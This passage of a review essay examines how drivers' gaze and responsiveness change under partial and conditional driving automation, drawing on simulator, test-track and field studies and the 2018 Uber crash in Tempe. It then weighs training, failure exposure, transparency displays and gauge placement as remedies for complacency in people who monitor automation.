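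Participants looked at similar points on the road in both conditions, but when the car was steering they looked further ahead and spent less time on each of the nearer points. Since the view was the same, the difference must come from who was steering. This is hard to call complacency, because someone supervising a car may have good reason to look further ahead for trouble. A measure that counts any look at the road would miss the change, and one that counts only looks at a small area near the car might record it as inattention.

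*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of areas matters at Level 3. In this simulator study, 34 people drove a route on which control alternated between driver and car. They had no other task. A tablet on the dashboard showed what the car was doing and what lay ahead.

The share of time participants spent fixating on the windscreen did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving. In automated driving, they looked at the tablet about 1.6 times as much as in manual driving and at the speedometer about a third as much. Looking less at the speedometer makes sense when the car controls the speed, though one passage of the paper contradicts its own estimates by describing more attention to the speedometer under automation. The estimates also imply that, even in automated driving, the tablet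 received only about a fiftieth as much fixation time as the windscreen, although the abstract stresses prolonged looking at the tablet.

Cai and colleagues merged the road, the landscape on either side and a light band into a single windscreen area, so a look at the landscape counted the same as a look at the road. Drivers also used the two modes on different parts of the route, with different traffic.

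Their result contrasts with that of Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), whose drivers had other tasks to do. Those drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving, compared with 75.4% during manual driving. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that people at Level 3 look away largely because they have something else to look at. What drivers were doing just before may also matter. According to *An On-Road Assessment of Driver Secondary Task Engagement and Performance*, participants engaged less in other tasks in a mode that allowed them to look away if they first had to drive manually for a short time.

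Some looks away from the road at Level 2 are part of supervising the car. *Eyes Off the Road* (Ekambaram Thondaiman, Omidokun and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study with 36 drivers, kept the abilities of a Level 2 system the same but varied how its functions were grouped. Drivers who had to switch on each function separately spent significantly more time checking the status display. Drivers whose speed functions were combined, with steering kept separate, watched the road more steadily. Drivers who spend much of their time looking away from the road may therefore be trying hard to supervise a confusing system.

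### After weeks of use

A week or a single simulator session may be too short to show how people settle into using automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for about a month. In *Rinse and repeat* (2024; journal version 2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues analysed data from 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The data cover 139.9 hours of driving, all on limited-access roads such as motorways and at more than 25 mph.

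The researchers coded what drivers were doing rather than where they looked. Their main measure was the share of time spent on "visual-manual" activities, which include using a phone, operating the car's controls, eating and grooming. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two. The three groups drove at different times, and Volvo's dealers updated the software between those periods.

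| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to have been cautious with Pilot Assist at first and then relaxed, though the last column makes this reading less certain. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving shared among ten people, or roughly nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, drinking, grooming or handling objects. A single long meal could have a large effect on that figure. Group A's rise with Pilot Assist was statistically significant for traditional activities such as eating, but not for all activities combined.

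Group C used Pilot Assist far more than the other two groups but showed no clear change over the month, because its drivers were already busy with other things about a third of the time in the first two weeks. Why they differed cannot be determined from the data, since they also had newer software, were introduced to the system differently, and drove more than twice as long as either other group. They may also have formed their habits within days, too soon for a comparison of two-week periods to detect.

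Drivers in groups A and C also did significantly more of these activities while driving manually as the month went on, probably because they were getting used to a borrowed car and its cameras. This may also explain some of the increase with Pilot Assist.

These activities also only partly indicate where a driver is looking. A driver can hold a phone while watching the road, and holding a phone made up 9.0 percentage points of group C's overall 22.6%. A driver can also stare at the scenery without doing any of the listed activities.

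IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), a news article about an earlier analysis of group A, carries a correction added after the researchers found errors in the video coding. According to the correction, drivers using Pilot Assist were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. That figure seems to come from a different comparison. In *Rinse and repeat*, an odds ratio of 17.4 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving during the last two weeks, while the odds ratio for the change over time is 9.55.

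In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues directly coded the gaze of 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers were new to partial automation and covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The researchers examined the period from 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after each of the car's reminders to keep hold of the wheel. On average, drivers spent 74% of this time looking at the road, mirrors or windows, 16% at the central display and 11% elsewhere.

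Around the 98% of reminders that did not escalate, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. But the share spent looking at the display fell by 8 points, so the share spent looking at the road can't have changed much. The Model 3 shows the speed and everything else on that display, and new drivers probably needed less time to read it as they learned the layout. The results would therefore show a clear decline in attention if looks at the display were excluded, but almost no change if they were counted with other looks away from the road.

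These periods overrepresent moments in the month when drivers had loosened their grip, because the car issued reminders when its sensors detected too little movement of the steering wheel. About a third of the unescalated reminders also lacked usable gaze data, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The researchers acknowledge that, without manual driving for comparison, they could not separate growing used to Autopilot from growing used to the car.

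Practice also changes gaze over shorter periods. In Forster and colleagues' simulator study, drivers switching from manual driving to Level 2 moved their gaze between areas about 44 times in the first round and about 10 times in the fifth, according to the fitted curve. The researchers interpret this as more efficient scanning, but they did not adjust the counts for how long the switch took, and practised drivers probably finished sooner.

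General driving experience may also matter. He and Donmez (2019) tested 32 drivers in manual driving and another 32 at Level 2 in a simulator, and half of each group were novices. Novices and experienced drivers tapped an on-screen side task at similar rates in manual driving, but novices tapped more at Level 2. Most on-road studies recruit experienced drivers, so they may understate how much new drivers turn to other things.

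### The problem of easy traffic

Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and they tend to do so when driving is easy. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* explains that most current systems are meant for interstates and other freeways. Comparing automated driving with all manual driving would therefore partly compare freeways with city streets.

Even on one road, drivers can look away more with automation on simply because they use it more in light traffic. Suppose drivers look away 30% of the time in light traffic and 15% in heavy traffic, whether or not the car is steering. If 80% of automated driving takes place in light traffic, but only 40% of manual driving does, drivers will look away 27% of the time with automation and 21% without it, a gap of 6 points caused entirely by the difference in traffic.

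A driver may also switch automation on to answer a message. In that case, the driver already wanted to look away, though automation might still have made it possible. Without automation, the driver might have waited or read the message anyway.

The on-road studies, and the Leeds experiment, deal with these problems to different degrees.

| Study | What was similar in the comparison | What could still differ | How looking changed with automation |
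|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and Carney | Drivers and commute | Traffic when Autopilot was on | Longer glances and clusters off the road |
| Noble and colleagues | Drivers; system available throughout | Reasons for leaving it off | More time off the road |
| Reagan and colleagues | Type of road; minimum speed | Traffic, and how much each driver used the system | More side activity in some groups and periods |
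| Morando and colleagues, with Volvo data | Straight roads, speed, distance to the car ahead, light | Most of the drivers | Glance lengths distributed in a similar way |
| The Leeds experiment | The whole view | Nothing visible, but no real traffic | Gaze further ahead on the road |

Morando, Victor and Dozza matched road conditions most closely among the on-road studies. They selected about 163 hours of driving in Volvo cars in western Sweden, all at more than 60 km/h on nearly straight roads, without hard braking or safety warnings. They sorted these data by whether the driver was following another car and whether it was dark. The distributions of on-road and off-road glance lengths had similar shapes with and without assistance, although the researchers conclude that gaze depended on automation as well as on the car ahead and the lighting.

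This is a weaker test of Level 2 than readers might expect from the hours of driving. The cars controlled their speed but nudged the steering only when they approached a lane marking, so drivers still had to steer. Only three of the 17 drivers contributed both manual and assisted driving, so differences between people could have hidden an effect of assistance or produced a false one.

Comparing the same driver shortly before and after the car takes over gives a better match. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* made this comparison in 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after they engaged Autopilot, glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased too. Traffic rarely changes that quickly, so the effect seems to hold when conditions are similar. How quickly glances shifted also suggests that drivers were using the freedom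 Autopilot gave them rather than slowly losing vigilance. However, some of the glances may have been to check that Autopilot was on, and some drivers may have engaged it because they already meant to look away.

Differences between drivers can matter as much as differences between roads. In the last two weeks of the Volvo trial, the odds of side activity in group C, calculated from the raw percentages, were about 2.2 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. In the researchers' statistical model, which allowed for repeated observations of the same people, the ratio was 1.34 and no longer significant. A likely reason is that the drivers who used Pilot Assist most also did the most side activity, whether or not the system was on.

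Researchers could avoid most of these problems by deciding at random when each driver uses the system. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* included experimental sessions in which researchers set the conditions, and its results point in a different direction from the field trials. Drivers performed a detection task, in which slower responses to a simple signal indicate a higher workload. The results suggested a higher workload at Level 2 than without automation, and the Foundation thinks these drivers may have been paying more attention to their surroundings. However, drivers who know they are being tested may supervise a car more conscientiously than they would on an ordinary commute. Workload also does not show where drivers were looking, so researchers would need gaze recordings from the same sessions to test whether Level 2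 kept drivers' eyes on the road.

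## Do drivers who look away respond later or worse?

Looking away from the road does harm only if the driver then responds late or badly to something that happens. The risk depends partly on whether the car alerts the driver. A Level 3 car that reaches its limits issues a takeover request, usually with a sound, which brings the driver's eyes back to the road. In an automation miss, which driving researchers often call a silent failure, the car gives no alert, so a driver looking at a phone has no reason to look up.

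Response time and response quality also need separate measures. Zhang et al. (2019) divide a takeover into stages: the driver perceives the signal, processes the information, chooses a response, moves hands and feet into position, and steers or brakes. Researchers can time how long the driver takes to look back at the road, reach the wheel and act. These times don't measure how good the action was, since a driver can swerve promptly into an occupied lane. Researchers therefore also count collisions or measure how narrowly drivers avoided them.

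### Failures without an alert

An early simulator experiment put drivers on an automated highway where the system ignored a merging car. Half of the drivers did not retake control, and 14% responded too late to avoid a collision. The researchers, de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, later answered their critics in *Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (1999). The results do not show whether the drivers who failed to act had looked away or had watched the car merge and waited for the system to brake.

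In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) recorded gaze on a test track, so they could tell these apart. Their 106 participants, all Volvo employees, supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable model of a stationary car, leaving participants about 3 seconds before they would hit it. They could also have seen the obstacle briefly in a curve about 14 seconds before reaching it.

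In the first experiment, 30 participants received only brief instructions to supervise. More than a third looked away for longer than 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself 2 seconds before impact, and only one participant had started to steer by then.

The other 76 participants drove a car that did not brake for the obstacle. They had fuller instructions and were reminded to watch the road if they looked away too much. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, they had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle. Keeping their hands on the wheel did not seem to help. Of the 30 participants whom the car also reminded to hold the wheel, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of 30 similar participants who were reminded only to watch the road.

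### Crashing into an object in plain view

Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 15 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 5 seconds. They missed the failure by the third route, in which the driver looks in time but doesn't respond. The paper is best known for this finding, but in its data, drivers who looked away were more likely to crash than those who didn't. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages for the 60 participants in the third experiment.

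| Where drivers looked in the last 5 seconds | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| On the road throughout | 51 | 10 (20%) |
| Away from the road at least once | 9 | 6 (67%) |

If looking away were unrelated to crashing, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Part of the gap may exist because drivers who have noticed an obstacle keep watching it. But the gap was about as large from 10 to 5 seconds before the obstacle, when the car ahead had not yet swerved. Of the drivers who looked away in that period, 53% crashed, compared with 16% of those who did not. Drivers who had already spotted the obstacle in the curve would have had a reason to keep watching, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of looking away.

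Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mistaken expectation. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, some drivers assumed it would also deal with the obstacle. One said he had been about to steer but thought the car would steer away from the bag. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realized too late that they needed to intervene. Yet they had been told in training, in most cases between a day and two weeks earlier, that the car did not detect objects on the road.

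Trust ratings fit this explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. But drivers gave these ratings after the event. A driver who has just hit an obstacle without braking has a motive to claim to have trusted the car, and one who had to steer around it has just learned not to trust it.

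Another possible explanation for some of the crashes is that the drivers didn't notice the obstacle. Ten of the 21 said they had not seen it until the car ahead swerved, although they had been looking toward it when it was visible earlier. Victor and colleagues think the drivers were attending but predicted wrongly. Both explanations could apply to the same driver, who might overlook the bag at first and then spend the last 3 seconds waiting for their own car to brake.

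The experiment had no group that drove by hand, so we can't tell how many of the 21 crashes automation caused. Some drivers might have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car with 3 seconds' notice. The participants also knew they were in a test, with two researchers in the car. Some said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

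*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared how drivers responded to hazards, such as a pedestrian approaching the road from the left, when they drove manually and when a Level 2 system drove. With the system on, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision, but they showed little sign of looking at the hazards later. The only significant delay in first looking was for a pedestrian who did not become a hazard. The researchers suspect this was a chance result, because drivers typically looked at the pedestrian before the event began to differ from the version in which the pedestrian did become a hazard.

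Here the delay seems to arise between looking and acting. One reason may be that drivers with their hands off the wheel have further to move. Another may be that drivers supervising a car wait to see whether it slows down by itself, whereas most participants driving by hand slowed or steered before they had to. Waiting may be reasonable, but it leaves less time to respond if the car does not slow down.

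### When the car asks for help

With a takeover request, drivers don't have to notice the failure themselves, but those who have been looking elsewhere may still need longer to work out what to do.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, tested this with 89 drivers in a simulator at Daimler. The car followed another vehicle on a motorway at 120 km/h while the drivers, as instructed, typed text and searched the internet on the central display. After two easy takeovers with 12 seconds' notice, the drivers faced a hard one. The vehicle ahead swerved around a broken-down car, and the takeover request came when the driver's car was between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds from the broken-down car. The system also began to brake gently, which extended the time to impact to between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds. A line of cars had just filled the left lane, so the only safe response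 was to brake hard.

The researchers then grouped the drivers by their number of looks at the display and their longest look away from the road during the minute before the request.

| Group | Longest look away (average) | Share of the minute spent looking at the road | Average time from request to braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, very long looks at the display (20 drivers) | 44 seconds | 1% | 2.31 seconds |
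| In between (36 drivers) | 21 seconds | 5% | 1.86 seconds |
| Many shorter looks at the display (33 drivers) | 9 seconds | 13% | 1.63 seconds |

After the request, drivers took 0.69 seconds on average to look at the road and 1.14 seconds to touch the wheel. Neither time differed significantly between the groups. Braking time did differ significantly, and the drivers with the longest looks away braked about 0.7 seconds later than those with the shortest. At the speeds involved, a car covers roughly 19 metres in that time. Zeeb and colleagues conclude that all drivers return their eyes and hands almost by reflex when they hear the sound, and that the extra delay comes from drivers working out what is happening.

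The comparison of first looks excludes 27 drivers, though, because they had already looked at the road before the request and so had no time to first look. It therefore misses the most obvious advantage of looking up often, which is already having one's eyes on the road. On average, the drivers spent only about 7% of the last minute looking at the road, so about six of the 89 would be expected to be looking at it at any given moment. The swerve of the vehicle ahead may have drawn the eyes of the rest of the 27.

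The collisions are better evidence of how well drivers responded than of how quickly. Of the drivers with the longest looks away, 45% collided with something, compared with 15% of those with the shortest. That difference was significant, although the comparison across all three groups narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.059). Only two drivers in the experiment hit the broken-down car, and all the other collisions were with traffic in the left lane. These drivers had swerved when they should have braked, perhaps because they had not looked up as the line of cars went past and so did not know that the lane was full.

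The drivers were not assigned to their groups at random. Two-thirds were in the same group as about seven minutes earlier, which suggests a fairly stable habit, and people with that habit may also be less careful in other ways. The groups did not differ significantly in age, annual mileage or experience with driver assistance, but the researchers did not measure personality or driving style. The emergency was also deliberately harsh, and with more notice the same 0.7 seconds might not have affected who crashed.

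Drivers also first press the brake well before they regain full control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, used vehicle and eye-tracking measures to study how drivers resume control from an automated car, and put the time needed at about 15 seconds. A study that measures only the time until the driver first touches the brake will miss most of this period.

### The seconds before a crash

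A warning that something may be wrong gives drivers more information than a silent failure but less than a takeover request. Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017), in *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, tested such a warning with 75 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. A flashing yellow symbol meant that the system was uncertain, and drivers had to watch the road and decide whether to take over. In two of six events, the car ahead braked hard 3 seconds after the symbol appeared, leaving drivers another 3 seconds to avoid a collision.

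Before each warning, the researchers gave some drivers a clear view of the road and covered the screen partly or completely with grey "fog" for others. The fog lifted when the symbol appeared. One of the groups in heavy fog answered quiz questions shown on the screen, and one of the groups with a clear view repeated strings of numbers aloud.

This comes close to an experiment in which the researchers, rather than the drivers, decide who looks away. In the first critical event, 9 of the 30 drivers whose view had been completely blocked crashed, as did 9 of the 30 with a clear view. Not seeing the road beforehand made no visible difference once drivers had the warning and 6 seconds to use it. But with groups of this size, the true difference could be as large as about 23 percentage points in either direction. Louw and Merat also report in *Are you in the loop* that drivers' visual attention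 recovers quickly after short periods of not following the road.

After the warning, drivers who crashed looked in different places from those who did not. Nineteen drivers crashed in the first critical event. In the first 2 seconds after the fog lifted, about half of their fixations were on the centre of the road, compared with 71% in the first second and 84% in the next for drivers who avoided a crash. The pattern reversed in the third second, just before the car ahead braked, when the drivers who went on to crash had 97% of their fixations on the road centre, against 71% for the others. The drivers who crashed then kept staring ahead for the next 2 seconds.

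While the car ahead was starting to brake, the drivers who went on to hit it were looking at or near it. A system that checked only whether their eyes were on the road would have rated them as attentive. Averaged over the 6 seconds, drivers who crashed and those who did not showed no significant difference in how much they looked at the road centre. Louw and colleagues suggest that the drivers who crashed were either surprised by the automation or trusted it to cope, and responded too late. They found the pattern by comparing many short periods in a group of 19, so another experiment would need to confirm the details.

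The researchers recommend that cars direct drivers' attention to a hazard at least 6 seconds before a possible crash. Six seconds is the time their experiment allowed, and a quarter of the drivers still crashed. The experiment had no groups with 4, 8 or 10 seconds, so it can't show the minimum time drivers need.

Louw and colleagues' second critical event, about a quarter of an hour into a 20-minute drive, produced only 4 crashes because drivers had learned from the first. In the second experiment by Victor and colleagues, drivers seem to have learned much less from an earlier failure. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Louw and colleagues repeated the same event, while Victor and colleagues followed one kind of failure with another, so drivers may learn a car's limits one case at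 a time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system had been controlling the car for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job included intervening in emergencies. A camera inside the car filmed her, so investigators knew where she had been looking, which is rare. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

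The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator to brake in this kind of emergency.

The operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone at the start of the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's own display, but its records show that she did not interact with it near the time of the crash. Her phone account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, according to an account given at the NTSB's public meeting and quoted in Transport Topics. The final look began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

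From these times, we can separate the delay in looking from the delay in acting. The operator started to steer about 1 second after her eyes returned to the road. In the experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers braked 0.9 to 1.6 seconds after they first looked up (a rough estimate, because the two averages cover partly different drivers). Her response after looking up was therefore about as fast as anyone could expect, and nearly all of the harmful delay came before she looked up.

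A single 5-second look away from the road covered almost the whole time in which the pedestrian was in danger and the operator could have helped. A count of looks would have been misleading, because someone who looks down 23 times in three minutes also looks up about once every 8 seconds, which might seem like regular monitoring.

Investigators found that the operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. According to KVIA's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*, investigators put this time at two to four seconds. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation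 complacency. It also named Uber's poor safety culture, including weak oversight of its operators, as a contributing factor.

One recorded case can establish that this sequence happens: a person looks away, a hazard appears, the automation does not deal with it, and the person looks back too late. It can't show how risky such looks are, because nobody has counted the trips on which operators looked down just as often and nothing happened. It also can't show that automation caused the looking, since drivers also look at their phones when they steer by hand. The conclusion about an attentive operator is a judgement about what would probably have happened. The police officer who tested the visibility drove at 5 mph and knew there was a pedestrian to find. On the test track, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle although most of them had their eyes on the road.

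### When eyes on the road are necessary

How long a driver can safely look away depends on how soon a hazard would need a response. On a dry road, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph, and at that speed it covers 29 metres in 1.4 seconds. The Tempe operator would also have needed 0.9 to 1.6 seconds to react after looking up, so stopping in time would have required looking at the road about 2.5 to 3 seconds before impact. A shorter look down at the same moment might have done no harm. Drivers can't know when a hazard will appear, so they have to watch the road almost all the time if the car may fail silently and hazards can develop within a few seconds.

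A takeover request changes this only if the car detects the problem and issues the request early enough. Drivers can then look elsewhere until the request comes, but they still have to see the road, and often the neighbouring lanes, before they can choose a safe manoeuvre. The drivers who collided in the left lane had reacted to the request.

Watching the road is not enough, because a driver must also notice the hazard and realize that the car will not deal with it. Duley and colleagues found something similar when they placed automated gauges where people were already looking. A driver who sees a garbage bag ahead and expects the car to steer round it has no reason to act until the car fails to do so, and by then it may be too late.

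## Can training, information or display design restore looking?

People can look straight at a failure and still not act, so a remedy for complacency must get them both to look at the automated display more and to catch more failures. The extra looking must also help more than it harms their other tasks. Researchers have tried longer practice, exposure to failures, better information, new layouts and periods of manual control, but most measured only looking or only detection.

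### Practice

Practice could make the manual tasks easier, and someone who can hold the MATB's target steady with less effort should have more attention left for the gauges. Singh and colleagues (2001) tested this by giving people up to 60 minutes of training and found that longer training did not help them catch more of the automation's failures.

This result is only about detection. The practice may have freed some attention that people then used to track the target more closely, or it may have freed none. An hour of practice is also very little compared with a pilot's career, although experts miss failures in these experiments too.

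Variable-priority training tries to improve how people divide their attention. Trainees keep doing the same tasks, but the trainer changes which task matters most from one block to the next, so they have to practise shifting their attention instead of settling into one pattern. Metzger and colleagues (2000) tested whether this training reduces complacency, recording both performance and eye movements. They found only a trend in the hoped-for direction, which could easily be due to chance, so the training may help slightly or not at all.

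People can redirect their gaze when told what matters, as they did with the tracking targets in the 2022 experiment by Sato and colleagues. Telling people to put the gauges first would presumably make them look at the gauges more, but the time would have to come from tracking or fuel management. It is also unclear how long the effect would last. Thackray and Touchstone thought their instruction had kept students searching for two hours, but a pilot may spend months with equipment that never fails.

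### Experience of failures

Telling people that a system can fail may affect them less than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated process control system. A decision aid diagnosed faults and recommended how to fix them. Some participants saw a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong.

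The researchers measured checking by comparing the information participants opened on the screen before accepting a diagnosis with the information they needed to verify it. This gives a clearer standard than most gaze measures do. A diagnosis of a leak, for example, calls for particular readings, which a person either opens or does not. But opening a reading takes a deliberate action, unlike looking at a gauge that is always visible, and it does not show whether the person understood the reading.

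Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more. Participants in general still checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong recommendation from the aid tended to have checked least. Bahner and colleagues concluded that the training reduces the risk but may not remove it. That is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's broader conclusion, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

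The experiment measured checking soon after training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Laplace's rule gives some reason to think it could persist. Suppose one trainee sees 2 failures in 20 practice events and another sees none. Their estimates of the chance of failure are 13.6% and 4.5%. After another 1,000 events without a failure, the estimates fall to about 0.3% and 0.1%, but the first is still three times the second. If every second of delay adds to the harm, the first trainee should still look about 1.7 times as often. This assumes that people still give their training failures full weight, which seems unlikely after a year.

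The kind of failure people experience in training probably also matters. People who see the aid make wrong diagnoses learn to check its advice, but they may not learn to check when it is silent, as they must to catch an automation miss. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment, drivers learned little about obstacles from a car that had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes earlier.

Opening each reading to check it also takes time, and the fault continues meanwhile. Someone who verifies every diagnosis from a very reliable aid loses much of the speed the aid was meant to provide.

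### Knowing when the automation is likely to fail

Training with failures makes people more suspicious in general, but it would be more efficient for them to be suspicious when the automation is more likely to fail. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to achieve this in their eye-tracking version of the 1993 experiment by telling participants how the automation's reliability depended on the context.

Detection rose significantly under constant, highly reliable automation, the condition in which people had previously done worst. Bagheri and Jamieson attribute the improvement to more efficient allocation of attention, which they think came from a better understanding of how the automation behaved. Under this explanation, participants distributed their looks better but need not have looked more often overall.

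A hypothetical example shows how much better timing alone can help. Suppose an abnormal reading lasts 10 seconds and an operator looks at the gauges 180 times an hour. If the looks are evenly spaced, one every 20 seconds, the operator catches half of the failures. Now suppose the operator learns that 80% of failures occur in a particular 12-minute period of the hour. Looking every 10 seconds during that period takes 72 looks and catches every failure in it. Spreading the other 108 looks evenly over the remaining 48 minutes, about one every 27 seconds, catches 37.5% of the failures there. The operator now catches 87.5% of all failures without making extra looks or taking time from other tasks.

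The example also shows the risk that, outside the dangerous 12 minutes, the operator catches fewer failures than before. If the information is wrong, or a new kind of failure appears in a context everyone believed was safe, the operator will do worse than someone who never had it.

Bagheri and Jamieson compared their participants with those in earlier experiments who had received no such information, so the evidence is weaker than a significant result suggests. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how they were recruited or how well they understood the task. Randomly giving the information to half of one group would be a better test.

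Information can also fail to change behaviour, as it did for the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle despite what they had learned in training. Those drivers had only a few seconds to apply their knowledge to a single failure, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson's participants could use theirs to plan their scanning over many failures.

### Showing the automation's reasoning

A display can also explain what the automation is doing as it works, which researchers call transparency. If operators can see the reasons behind a recommendation, they should be able to spot a bad reason without redoing the whole analysis.

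Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested this in two experiments for the US Army. Participants guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated environment while a software agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong. The researchers treated accepting a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour. They also counted good suggestions that participants rejected, because someone who rejected everything would never appear complacent.

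In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who could see the agent's reasoning behaved less complacently. But when the researchers added information that made the choice more ambiguous, complacent behaviour increased again, performance fell and participants' trust matched the agent's quality less well.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and differences between individuals seemed to matter more than seeing the agent's reasoning, which made little difference. This is perhaps because an explanation helps most when it makes up for information the operator lacks. Someone who can compare the two routes directly has less need to know why the agent prefers one.

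A participant might accept a wrong suggestion without looking at the map, or after studying it and drawing the wrong conclusion, so acceptance alone does not show a failure to look. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, an analysis of the same kind of convoy task, used eye movements to try to separate these cases. The distinction matters for design because an explanation might improve the reasoning of participants who study the map without getting the others to look at it.

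### An Army study with a puzzling result

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about transparency in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They had 24 US Army aviators do four 10-minute blocks of a version of the MATB in which any of the four tasks could pass between the aviator and the automation. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks under way. The automation took over a task when the estimate was too high and gave one back when it was too low. In two blocks the system made these changes automatically, and in the other two it suggested them and the aviator decided.

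In half the blocks, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on and off. Aviators could also use the panel to adjust, within limits, how the system made decisions. Vogl and colleagues conclude in their summary that the panel increased workload and worsened multitasking and system monitoring. They recommend hiding such information during demanding phases of flight.

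Their own averages show the opposite. They reversed the sign of the performance scores in their results table so that high numbers always mean high workload. The table below restores the original direction, so a higher score means better performance.

| Measure | No panel, automatic switching | No panel, aviator decides | Panel, automatic switching | Panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
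| System monitoring score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating after the block (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Percent dwell time on the monitoring task while automated | 5.3% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 4.3% |

Aviators monitored and multitasked better with the panel, unless the published signs or column headings are wrong. Both differences are statistically significant. Workload ratings and scores on tracking and fuel management barely changed, so the panel did not clearly harm performance on the other tasks.

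The confusion may come from how the researchers combined their measures. They found that the panel had a statistically significant effect on an overall workload score, which they built using principal components analysis, a method that condenses many measures into a few. The plus and minus signs of the components are arbitrary, so readers need the original measures to tell whether the panel raised or lowered workload.

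The awareness results are also more mixed than the summary suggests. When the researchers paused the task to ask questions, aviators understood the current situation somewhat better without the panel (an average score of 0.78, against 0.70 with it) but predicted what would happen next much better with it (0.63 against 0.29). Vogl and colleagues nevertheless credit the display without the panel with an advantage on both.

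The aviators spent slightly more time looking at the automated monitoring task with the panel than without it, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27). The monitoring score does not show whether they caught the automation's failures, because it combines the accuracy and speed of responses to a set of lights. A faster press on an obvious light would raise it.

The panel could hardly have helped with silent failures. It showed why the automation took over a task or gave it back, but not whether the automation was doing the task badly. The agent in the convoy experiments gave reasons for recommendations that might themselves be wrong. To get people to look at a gauge when it needs checking, a designer would do better to show how uncertain the automation is about that gauge. Even then, people would have to divide their attention between the display and the tasks it was meant to protect.

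### Moving the gauges

In the original MATB experiments, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle. People may have neglected the gauges partly because looking at them took more effort. If so, moving the gauges to the centre should help, as the SEEV model would predict.

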